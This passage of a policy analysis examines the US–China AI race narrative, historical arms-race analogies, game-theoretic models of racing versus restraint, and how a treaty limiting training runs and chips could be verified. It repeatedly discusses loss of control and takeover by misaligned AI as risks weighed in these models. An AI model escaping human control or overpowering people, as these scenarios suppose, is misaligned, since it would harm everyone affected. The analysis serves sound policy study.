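| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2017 | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
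| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook, 2018 | Restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put America behind China | Lighter regulation |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first | Tighter export controls |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser export controls |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI must prevail over AI built by the CCP (its submission mentions China more than 30 times) | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, fewer copyright limits on training data |

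The charge of fiction best fits a claim Altman made to American intelligence officials in 2017. One of them later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

The research shows who used the narrative and what they stood to gain, but it cannot show what Washington would have done without them. China's 2017 plan and its progress in AI would have worried American officials anyway. A claim also isn't false just because someone benefits from it, and companies that wanted opposite chip policies both found the race narrative useful. One of the co-authors edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article discloses this and names the foundation as a backer of organisations that shaped Biden's China policy.

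### The German bomb

Aschenbrenner often compares AI with the Manhattan Project, which began as a race against a rival that had largely stopped running.

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and had stopped selling uranium from mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. But in early 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. In June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, let the work continue on a small scale. The Manhattan Project began that summer. It cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, while the Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

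In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos that December for reasons of conscience. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The case shows that a country can race against an opponent that isn't racing, and that the project can continue after the reason for it is gone. But it does not show that believing in a race creates one, at least with Germany. The American project was secret, so it could not have provoked the Germans. The two countries were also at war for most of that time, and underestimating Germany could have been catastrophic. Chinese AI companies, unlike the German physicists, are only months behind the Americans.

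The Soviet Union fits the criticism better. In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, which he took as a sign that they were working on a bomb. Soviet spies later obtained the American design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The race against Germany therefore helped start a race with the Soviet Union. Flyorov's letter also weakens Hanania's suggestion that American labs should improve their security quietly to avoid alerting Beijing. If leading labs suddenly went quiet, Chinese researchers would probably notice.

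### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A year after the missile test, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest figures. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

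The missile gap was imaginary. Satellite photographs helped bring the estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25 by September 1961, and the true number of missiles ready to fire was about four. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February that there was no gap. Yet the United States went on to deploy 1,054 long-range land-based missiles, 1,000 of them Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. The Soviet Union then built up its own long-range force and passed the American total around 1970.

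This case is closer to the critics' argument. People with something to gain promoted an exaggerated threat, which helped to justify a real build-up, and the rival responded to it. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in the technology industry's lobbying on China, and they warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold.

However, the Soviet Union already wanted a large missile force and would have built one anyway, though perhaps more slowly. Khrushchev also encouraged the Americans to overestimate his arsenal by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, whereas the Chinese government says it does not want a race. The Americans were wrong about how many missiles existed, which satellites could check. In AI, Chinese companies' models really are close to the American ones, so the main dispute is about what the Chinese government intends,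 which satellites cannot show.

### Would Beijing have woken up anyway?

Aschenbrenner's first defence is that he is mostly describing what will happen. This only partly answers the criticism, because a forecast about governments can change what they do if officials read it.

Aschenbrenner's better defence is that AI itself will alarm Beijing. Dwarkesh Patel asked him in their 2024 interview whether his writing might alert Beijing. According to Hanania, he acknowledged a hard trade-off and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him. He did not want to alarm Beijing further, but he expected AI to do so anyway. In the essay he predicts that the CCP will take note as AI begins to automate software engineering, companies reach valuations of $10 trillion and developers build trillion-dollar clusters, all of which any government would notice whatever anyone wrote.

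Some historical evidence supports him. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Many people have called the match China's Sputnik moment, and China published its national AI plan 16 months later. But the Obama administration had published an AI strategy in October 2016, so Chinese planners could have been reacting to either. Chinese advances also prompt race talk in the United States. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump took office, and his adviser David Sacks cited it as proof of a competitive race. Race talk is therefore partly a result of progress in AI, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

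Even if the framing has an effect, it may be small. Suppose visible progress alone gives a 30 percent chance that Beijing will mobilise, and American race talk raises it to 40 percent. If Beijing then mobilises, there is a three in four chance it would have done so anyway. But the increase would still matter a great deal if a race brought a serious risk of war or loss of control.

Three kinds of evidence could help to separate the two causes:

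- *Timing.* If progress matters most, Chinese policy should change after major model releases. If framing matters most, it should change after American speeches, plans and restrictions. The two often come together, as they did with Fable 5 in June 2026.
- *Reasons.* Internal Chinese documents might show whether officials were worried about what American models could do or about what Americans meant to do with them.
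- *Comparison.* Governments in Japan, France and India can see the same models, but hardly anyone in Washington describes them as rivals in a race. If they also began to pool chips and restrict their best models, progress alone would be a good explanation.

There is little public evidence of how Chinese officials or scholars received the essay itself, and the remark Sacks heard in Shanghai was about a government plan. Xiaomeng Lu thinks officials grew more concerned about safety as Chinese models caught up. That suggests Chinese progress changed their attitudes, but greater caution does not show that they decided to race.

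The criticism that describing AI as a race could start one is stronger against some of Aschenbrenner's advice than against the rest. Better security at American labs threatens nobody, even if Beijing notices it, but a public campaign to win a decisive military advantage over China would give Beijing a reason to race that it may not have now.

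## Is racing the rational choice for each side?

If both governments came to see superintelligence as Aschenbrenner does, each would have to choose between racing and holding back without being sure what the other would do. The rational choice depends largely on whether a country would do better by racing alone than if both held back. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, so he expects any treaty to collapse. Several critics start from his assumptions and reach the opposite conclusion.

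### Why Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to fail

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks a government that feared superintelligence enough to sign one would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each side would therefore be tempted to break the treaty by starting an intelligence explosion in secret, and would fear that the other was about to do the same. He adds that countries have struggled to make treaties work even on climate change, which he considers a much easier problem.

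Aschenbrenner supports this with a contrast from the Cold War. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals, but each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would have gained either of them very little. If both sides have 5,000 warheads and one secretly builds 100 more, it has 2 percent more than its rival, which can still destroy it. If both sides have none, 100 secret warheads could let one side dictate terms to the other. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence would be like an agreement to have no warheads. He also thinks arms limits are fragile when technology is changing quickly, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships after the First World War.

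The contrast is a good one, but it also suggests how to design a better agreement. Two countries could both keep powerful AI and agree on a ceiling well below superintelligence. The agreement would be fairly stable if breakout, the time a country that cheated would need to get from the ceiling to a decisive advantage, took longer than the other side needed to notice and catch up. If the other side needed four months, for example, cheating would gain little with a breakout of a year but would win with a breakout of three months. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest when the ceiling is close to the start of an intelligence explosion. He himself limits it to a tight race and the early period around superintelligence.

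### The two games

Aschenbrenner doesn't use game theory, but his argument describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to do what it expects the other to do. The table shows one country's payoffs in each game, where higher numbers are better.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
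|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, a country's expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, so a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent.

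In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival holds back with probability p, racing is worth 12p + (1 − p), or 1 + 11p, and holding back is worth 10p. Racing is worth more for every possible p, so learning more about the rival's intentions would not change the better choice. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a severe penalty for cheating, could make holding back worthwhile.

Countries do sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, usually because they expect to face each other again. Suppose each side gets 10 points a round while both keep an agreement. A side that cheats gets 12 once, and then both sides race forever and get 1 a round. Cheating gains 2 points now and loses 9 in every later round, so keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always above about 18 percent. A decisive advantage removes this protection because the loser never gets a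 chance to retaliate. If superintelligence turned out not to be decisive, the two countries would face each other again, and a treaty could survive even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How the same assumptions can count against racing

Katzke and Futerman argue that two well-informed governments would be in a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that both governments know this and care above all about survival. They then work out the consequences for a country that raced.

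One consequence is a higher risk of war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk:

- China might not understand what superintelligence can do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against.
- The United States might keep its progress secret, but it would have to hide enormous data centres and their power supply.
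- China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

Theft creates a similar problem. The United States gains little by racing if Chinese spies can steal the work, but China has more reason to attack if they can't.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make loss of control both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is. An AI system that could defeat a superpower would also be a mortal threat to the country that built it. To get so far ahead of every rival, the system would have to improve extremely fast, perhaps too fast for researchers to develop new ways to control it. They add that a successful project would concentrate power at home and might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

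For these reasons, they assign a far lower payoff to racing alone than to mutual restraint. The trust-dilemma payoffs above are theirs, except that this report swaps two numbers that appear to be reversed in their table. The table gives 2 to a country that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. With those numbers, holding back would be better whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. They write that if one side races, the other should race too, which is true only if the two numbers are swapped.

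They also give an example of a government that fears loss of control but races anyway. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It thinks that if it waits, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control. It will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. If it could reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 percent, it would wait.

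The example leaves out war, so racing looks safer in it than Katzke and Futerman think it is. If building superintelligence also brought an independent 15 percent chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.85), or 23.5 percent, and the United States should wait. The example also treats domination and extinction as equally bad. If loss of control means extinction, and China would run the same 10 percent risk of it, the United States should wait as long as it considers extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this view when scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than any chance of ending humanity.

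### Problems with the trust dilemma

The most doubtful number in Katzke and Futerman's model is the payoff of 2 for a country that races alone. With no rival close behind, that country would have the long lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety work. Its risk of losing control should therefore be lower than in a close race, so its payoff might be much higher than 2. Katzke and Futerman could answer that the rival would not hold back for long once it discovered the project, and that a very fast intelligence explosion is hard to control even without a competitor. That is a good answer if the rival is likely to find out, but a government confident of keeping the project secret would probably give itself a higher payoff.

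Katzke and Futerman also say that verification could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But the size of that gap doesn't settle how much trust the two sides need. If a is what a country loses by racing against a rival that holds back, and b is what it loses by holding back against a rival that races, then it should hold back only if

p > b / (a + b).

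With their numbers, a is 8 and b is 1, so a country should hold back if it is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent, sure that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, and mutual restraint were still worth 10 and a mutual race 1, the country would need to be more than 50 percent sure. If racing alone were still worth 2 but holding back alone were worth −100 instead of 0, because the rival's victory would be permanent, it would need to be about 93 percent sure. Aschenbrenner believes that a Chinese victory could be permanent, so even if he accepted that the two countries were in a trust dilemma, he could reasonably ask for very good verification.

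In a trust dilemma, a rational government will still race if it expects its rival to race, so knowing that the rival is rational isn't enough to predict what it will do. Katzke and Futerman are therefore mistaken when they suggest that two governments might trust each other simply because each knew the other was rational.

### How high the risk must be

In a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher works out how likely loss of control must be before the game changes. The post assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, and that if both race, each is equally likely to win. A winner that keeps control takes something worth W from the loser. A winner that loses control brings a disaster that costs each side D. If q is the chance of losing control, a country that races alone can expect

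(1 − q)W − qD.

This falls below zero, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, when q exceeds W / (W + D). If the disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10 percent.

The post is a response to Hunter Ash, who argued earlier in 2026 that AI is nothing like nuclear weapons. Ash wrote that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action, so the victim of a secret project could not retaliate. He concluded that deterrence would work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent. On the post's assumptions, the chance would need to be that high only if winning were at least as good as doom was bad, and few people would value victory so highly.

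However, even past the crossover, a treaty still requires each side to expect the other to comply. Under the post's assumptions, a country should hold back only if p is greater than (1 − q)W / qD. The table shows how confident the country would have to be that its rival would comply.

| Chance of losing control | Disaster 2 times as bad as winning is good | 9 times as bad | 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
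| 5% | Race regardless | Race regardless | 19% |
| 20% | Race regardless | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% | 1% |

These figures assume that the loser loses only as much as the winner gains. If defeat were as bad as the disaster, the 44 percent in the middle of the table would rise to 80 percent. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but cooperation would require far more trust.

According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10 percent is exactly the crossover point, where a country would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. The post is therefore right that cooperation is possible in theory "by lab CEOs' own lights", but that does not mean it would be easy. The model also leaves out the ordinary benefits of superintelligence, such as new medicines.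 One reader commented that a leader who hoped to avoid ageing and death might value winning much more than the model assumes.

### What the RAND model adds

In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out to build a neutral model for policymakers. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Neither knows the other's choice. The country that develops AGI first gets larger benefits, and the other gets smaller ones from adopting the technology later.

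Despite the title, this kind of model can produce either game. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 4, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent. Suppose also that accelerated AGI is risky, so both countries lose 2 if it comes first, whoever builds it. A country then gets 7 if neither accelerates, 7.2 if it accelerates alone, 5 if both accelerate, and 3.6 if only its rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 5 instead of 2, the same four outcomes are worth 7, 4.8, 2 and 1.2, and the game is a trust dilemma.

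This fits the main result of Abraham and colleagues. Countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of coming first are greater than the perceived risks of hurrying. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues think incentives will favour acceleration until the two sides can coordinate based on common knowledge of the dangers.

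The model is less useful for judging the treaty that Aschenbrenner dismisses. In the model, one of the countries is certain to build AGI, so they can agree to slow down but not to stop. Coming second always has a positive payoff, whereas Aschenbrenner fears that it would mean permanent subjection. Both countries also have the same beliefs about the risks, although disagreement about those risks may be the biggest obstacle to a treaty.

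In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also considers dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In another, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whatever happens. They favor this over trying to win or slow the race. If it worked, holding back alone would be less dangerous, and a country would need less trust in its rival to do so.

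### Tegmark's suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, goes further than Katzke and Futerman in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his reply to Amodei's plan for an "entente" of democracies. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

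His evidence is that nobody has published a convincing plan for controlling such a system. He argues that companies would have no good reason to keep a working plan secret, because each would much rather lose the race to a competitor that can control AGI than see unaligned machines take over.

Tegmark recommends going "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Governments would allow any tool that met national safety standards, and would ban AGI until developers could quantify its risk. He notes that regulators already require this for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001 percent per hour. Each country would adopt such standards in its own interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Once the United States and China had both adopted them, they could press other countries to follow.

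If Tegmark is right about the danger, neither government has any reason to cheat. A government that built AGI first would destroy itself, so its rival's promise would hardly matter. But this holds only if loss of control is close to certain. At a risk of 20 percent, some governments would take the gamble, especially if they thought the alternative was permanent authoritarian rule. One reader of the essay called the choice between loss of control and authoritarian rule a crucial point of disagreement. Tegmark gives good reasons to think nobody knows how to control AGI yet, but they don't show that the first country to build it would almost certainly lose control of it.

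Tool AI could also undermine the ban on AGI. For example, a tool that writes excellent code speeds up AI research. If both countries developed such tools as fast as they could, a government that later decided to break the ban would already be closer to AGI. Tegmark's standards would have to cover research inside laboratories as well as products on sale, and he says that dangerous development should also need approval.

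### Two papers against racing

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the most detailed case that racing is not in a country's interest. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that they think supporters of a race have in mind, then change its payoffs in three steps. The last column follows from their numbers.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Holding back is better if the rival's chance of doing so is above |
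|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never better |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never better |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never better (a tie if the rival is certain to hold back) |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The dangers they add include a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. They also argue that a race would weaken safety research. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful to a developer that feels unable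 to stop when a system fails them.

Their doubts about a decisive advantage rest on theft, sabotage and the possibility that AI will improve gradually. Here they write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get a trust dilemma only by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They justify this mainly by the benefits of international cooperation, so a reader who doubts that cooperation will work has little reason to accept the higher value. They could have avoided this by lowering the payoff for racing alone, since a lone racer can also lose control of its AI. They mention that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, but leave this out of their numbers, which they say are meant only to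 rank the outcomes.

They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider this case unrealistic, because no country is certain to race and one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. That is a fair reply while Beijing is not visibly racing. It would be much weaker if Beijing mobilised, the situation Aschenbrenner tells Americans to prepare for.

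In October 2026 the same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall published a more direct reply to Aschenbrenner. They argue that the United States could lose a race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI it built. They are especially worried about the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one would go ahead.

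Unlike Katzke and Futerman, they are cautious about treaties. They doubt that states would accept enough monitoring, and they expect better algorithms to eventually allow superintelligence to be built on widely available hardware. That would make breakout easier over time, which partly supports Aschenbrenner. They put more hope in shared safety research, which could succeed even if a treaty failed, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

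However, shared research could make racing more tempting by making it safer. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, cutting the risk of losing control from 20 percent to 5 percent would turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. The countries would be better off if they were going to race anyway, because their race would be a quarter as likely to end in disaster, but worse off if the lower risk tempted one of them to break an agreement that would otherwise have held.

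### Which beliefs lead to which game

A reader who thinks superintelligence would be decisive and easy to control should see a prisoner's dilemma and agree with Aschenbrenner that a treaty would probably fail. Someone who thinks loss of control is almost certain should agree with Tegmark that nobody should build it, whatever the other side does. In the trust dilemma, which lies between those views, each government's decision depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back. The more terrible and permanent a rival's victory would be, the more confident a government has to be before it holds back too.

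Doubts that superintelligence would give one side a decisive advantage make cooperation easier, because each side sees less to gain from racing and less to lose if the other cheats. But these doubts may also reduce the fear of losing control of AI, which in a trust dilemma leads each side to prefer mutual restraint. An AI that could not defeat a nuclear power might be less able to overpower humanity if it escaped, though it could still do enormous harm, for example with engineered pathogens.

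Aschenbrenner's beliefs fit a demanding trust dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks rushing through an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, and a government that broke a treaty while fearing discovery would probably rush. He also thinks the side that came second might never catch up. These beliefs suggest a treaty might be worth keeping, but only with strong evidence that the other side was keeping it too. He is right that good intentions would not be enough, but calling a treaty "fanciful" is too strong unless such evidence is impossible to get.

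Both governments would also have to take the danger seriously. Suppose losing control of superintelligence would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and Washington put the risk of losing control at 5 percent while Beijing put it at 20 percent. Washington would race whatever Beijing did, and Beijing would have to race too if it knew what Washington believed. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. If so, the two countries could end up in a race even though one of them would have kept a treaty.

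## Could the two countries verify an agreement, and have they begun to negotiate one?

A treaty on superintelligence would hold only if each government could tell whether the other was complying. The United States and China could probably detect each other's largest training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Detecting research that makes small runs as effective as large ones would be much harder. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had announced no negotiations on limiting what either could build.

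### What inspectors could see

An agreement to stay below superintelligence would probably limit the size of training runs, so each side would have to know where the other's chips were and roughly what they were used for. It would also have to limit research, because better methods produce more capable models with the same chips.

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The US government wanted companies to report runs larger than 100 septillion (10²⁶) operations (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). No company had yet carried out one that large. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 13,000 of them could finish such a run in 90 days. The chips and their cooling would draw about 20 megawatts.

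| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Very large data centres, during construction and in use | Small or scattered sites, and what any site is computing |
| A register of chips | Who owns each new chip | Chips sold before the register began, and smuggled ones |
| Inspections | Whether the chips at a declared site match the register, and whether anyone has tampered with them | Undeclared sites |
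| Reports from the chips themselves | Whether a chip is busy when its owner says it is idle | Chips that never report, and the purpose of the work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Banned research and secret sites | Small, loyal teams, and research done by AI systems |

Satellites are best at detecting the largest projects. Belfield thought that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of H100s or their equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Nobody could hide that, but a government could violate an agreement with much less. Twenty megawatts, for example, is only about 1/3,500 of the growth in China's electricity consumption in 2024.

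Chips should be easier to trace than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers. He would give every advanced chip a unique identity, record each change of owner and audit the owners at random.

That would cover new chips but not those already in use, and the first count of those would have to be very accurate. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, so a government that hid 13,000 would be hiding about 1 percent of one year's supply, or a few percent if the chips were weaker than H100s.

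Declared chips are much easier to check. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run. If a government diverted 1 percent of its declared chips, testing 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip.

However, a busy chip might be doing something the treaty allows, such as answering customers' questions. Reasoning models make such use harder to tell apart from training. Developers train them largely by having them attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, so much of the training looks like ordinary use.

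### Algorithms that need fewer chips

The most detailed public proposal for a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The proposal cites research showing that the number of computing operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which is close to Aschenbrenner's figure of half an order of magnitude a year.

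A fixed ceiling on training runs would therefore allow better models every year, and a cheater would need a smaller and smaller hidden cluster to train a model of any given ability. The table shows what it would take, at that pace, to match a model that needs 100 septillion operations today.

| Years of further research | Operations needed | H100s for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 septillion | 13,000 | 20 megawatts |
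| 2 | 11 septillion | 1,400 | 2 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 septillion | 160 | 240 kilowatts |
| 6 | 0.14 septillion | 18 | 26 kilowatts |

After two years, satellites would help little, and after six, the cheater could work in an ordinary office building. Steady progress would give inspectors some warning, but a single discovery might not. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, which amounted to nearly two years of progress at once. Belfield concedes that his scheme would be much less useful if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread one training run across many sites.

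Scher and colleagues would deal with this by banning the research. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, which is few enough for intelligence agencies to follow and for inspectors to interview. Inspectors would also examine medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done banned research.

Detecting secret research is the weakest part of any agreement, because a few people with a few chips can start developing a good idea. A Chinese researcher who reported a secret state project to foreigners would risk far more than an American one would, so Washington could rely on whistleblowers less than Beijing could. If AI systems did most of the research, as Aschenbrenner expects, inspectors would have few people to interview.

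### When inspection reveals too much

A country might refuse even a good inspection system. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to show that a country is keeping its word, but not so much that they help its rival attack it. If one government needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

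Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. Iraq's government had reason to fear that weapons inspectors would also learn things that would help the United States overthrow it.

The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because inspectors could learn things worth stealing. An inspector who studied a training run closely enough to confirm that it used no forbidden methods might remember the permitted ones and pass them on, whereas counting missiles doesn't teach an inspector how to build them. A rival could also use a complete register of chips to choose which buildings to bomb. The United States has more to lose from theft because it is ahead, while China might not want to reveal how few good chips it has.

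Engineers could ease the problem by designing inspections that reveal less. With the puzzles Belfield describes, the auditor learns whether a chip is busy but not what it is working on. Both governments would have to trust the equipment, though. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed putting location tracking in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Scher and colleagues consider remote checks immature. They want inspectors to start with continuous physical access to the chips, which would reassure each side more but also reveal more.

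### Telling a superintelligence project from ordinary AI

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that verification has worked in the past when inspectors could distinguish a weapon from civilian technology and the weapon was not integrated into the rest of the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. If they are right, inspectors could monitor a few exceptional sites and leave hospitals, banks and factories alone.

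The largest training runs stand out, at least while they need enormous clusters. But the project that leads to superintelligence may well be the next version of a commercial product. Companies train their best models with the same staff and the same kinds of chips that they use to serve customers. Inspectors could recognise a run by its size without being able to tell what its owners meant to do with the result.

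A treaty could avoid this problem by banning every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, but both countries would then lose the civilian benefits of larger models too. A lower limit would make violations easier for inspectors to recognise, but both countries would have to give up more of those benefits.

Katzke and Futerman's claim fits an intelligence explosion least well. A lab with a good enough model could begin one by running many copies of it as researchers, in data centres that would look the same as when the copies are serving customers. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections. They want to stop AI development before anyone builds such a model.

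### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the MIRI draft, published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. The two of them would be the first members of an executive council, and a technical body would run the inspections. The main rules are:

- *Training runs.* Nobody may carry out a run of more than 1 septillion operations (10²⁴). Runs between a hundredth of that and the limit need approval and monitoring. Smaller ones are free.
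- *Chips.* Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000.
- *Research.* Members ban work that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. They exempt specialised AI, such as self-driving cars.
- *Duration.* The limits stay until developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

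The limit on training is well below what companies already do. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and the largest American runs took far more. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train replacements on that scale.

Sixteen H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about two years to reach the limit, so an unmonitored cluster would pose little threat at first. If research continued at its usual pace for three more years, the same chips could match that two-year run in under a month. So the cap on chips would be safe only while the ban on research held.

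Members would first try to enforce the rules through diplomacy, sanctions and export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. If those failed, they could disrupt a dangerous project by other means, which Scher and colleagues compare with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. This might work against a small country, but against the United States or China it could lead to war between nuclear powers. Sanctions might not be enough to stop a government that expected to win permanently.

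An open breach could also be quick, because the chips would still exist. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 100 septillion operations in 12 days. Nobody knows how much more it would need to do to reach superintelligence, but its rival would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that scrapping the chips and the factories might extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but they decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI.

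They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could misuse the power to track researchers. But they argue that superintelligence would be more dangerous to freedom, since it might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology.

They also say that the United States would give up its lead. If both countries trained models below the same low limit, the larger American clusters would matter much less. China should therefore find such a limit more appealing than a proportional slowdown, which would leave it behind for longer.

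### A ten-year delay: Plan A

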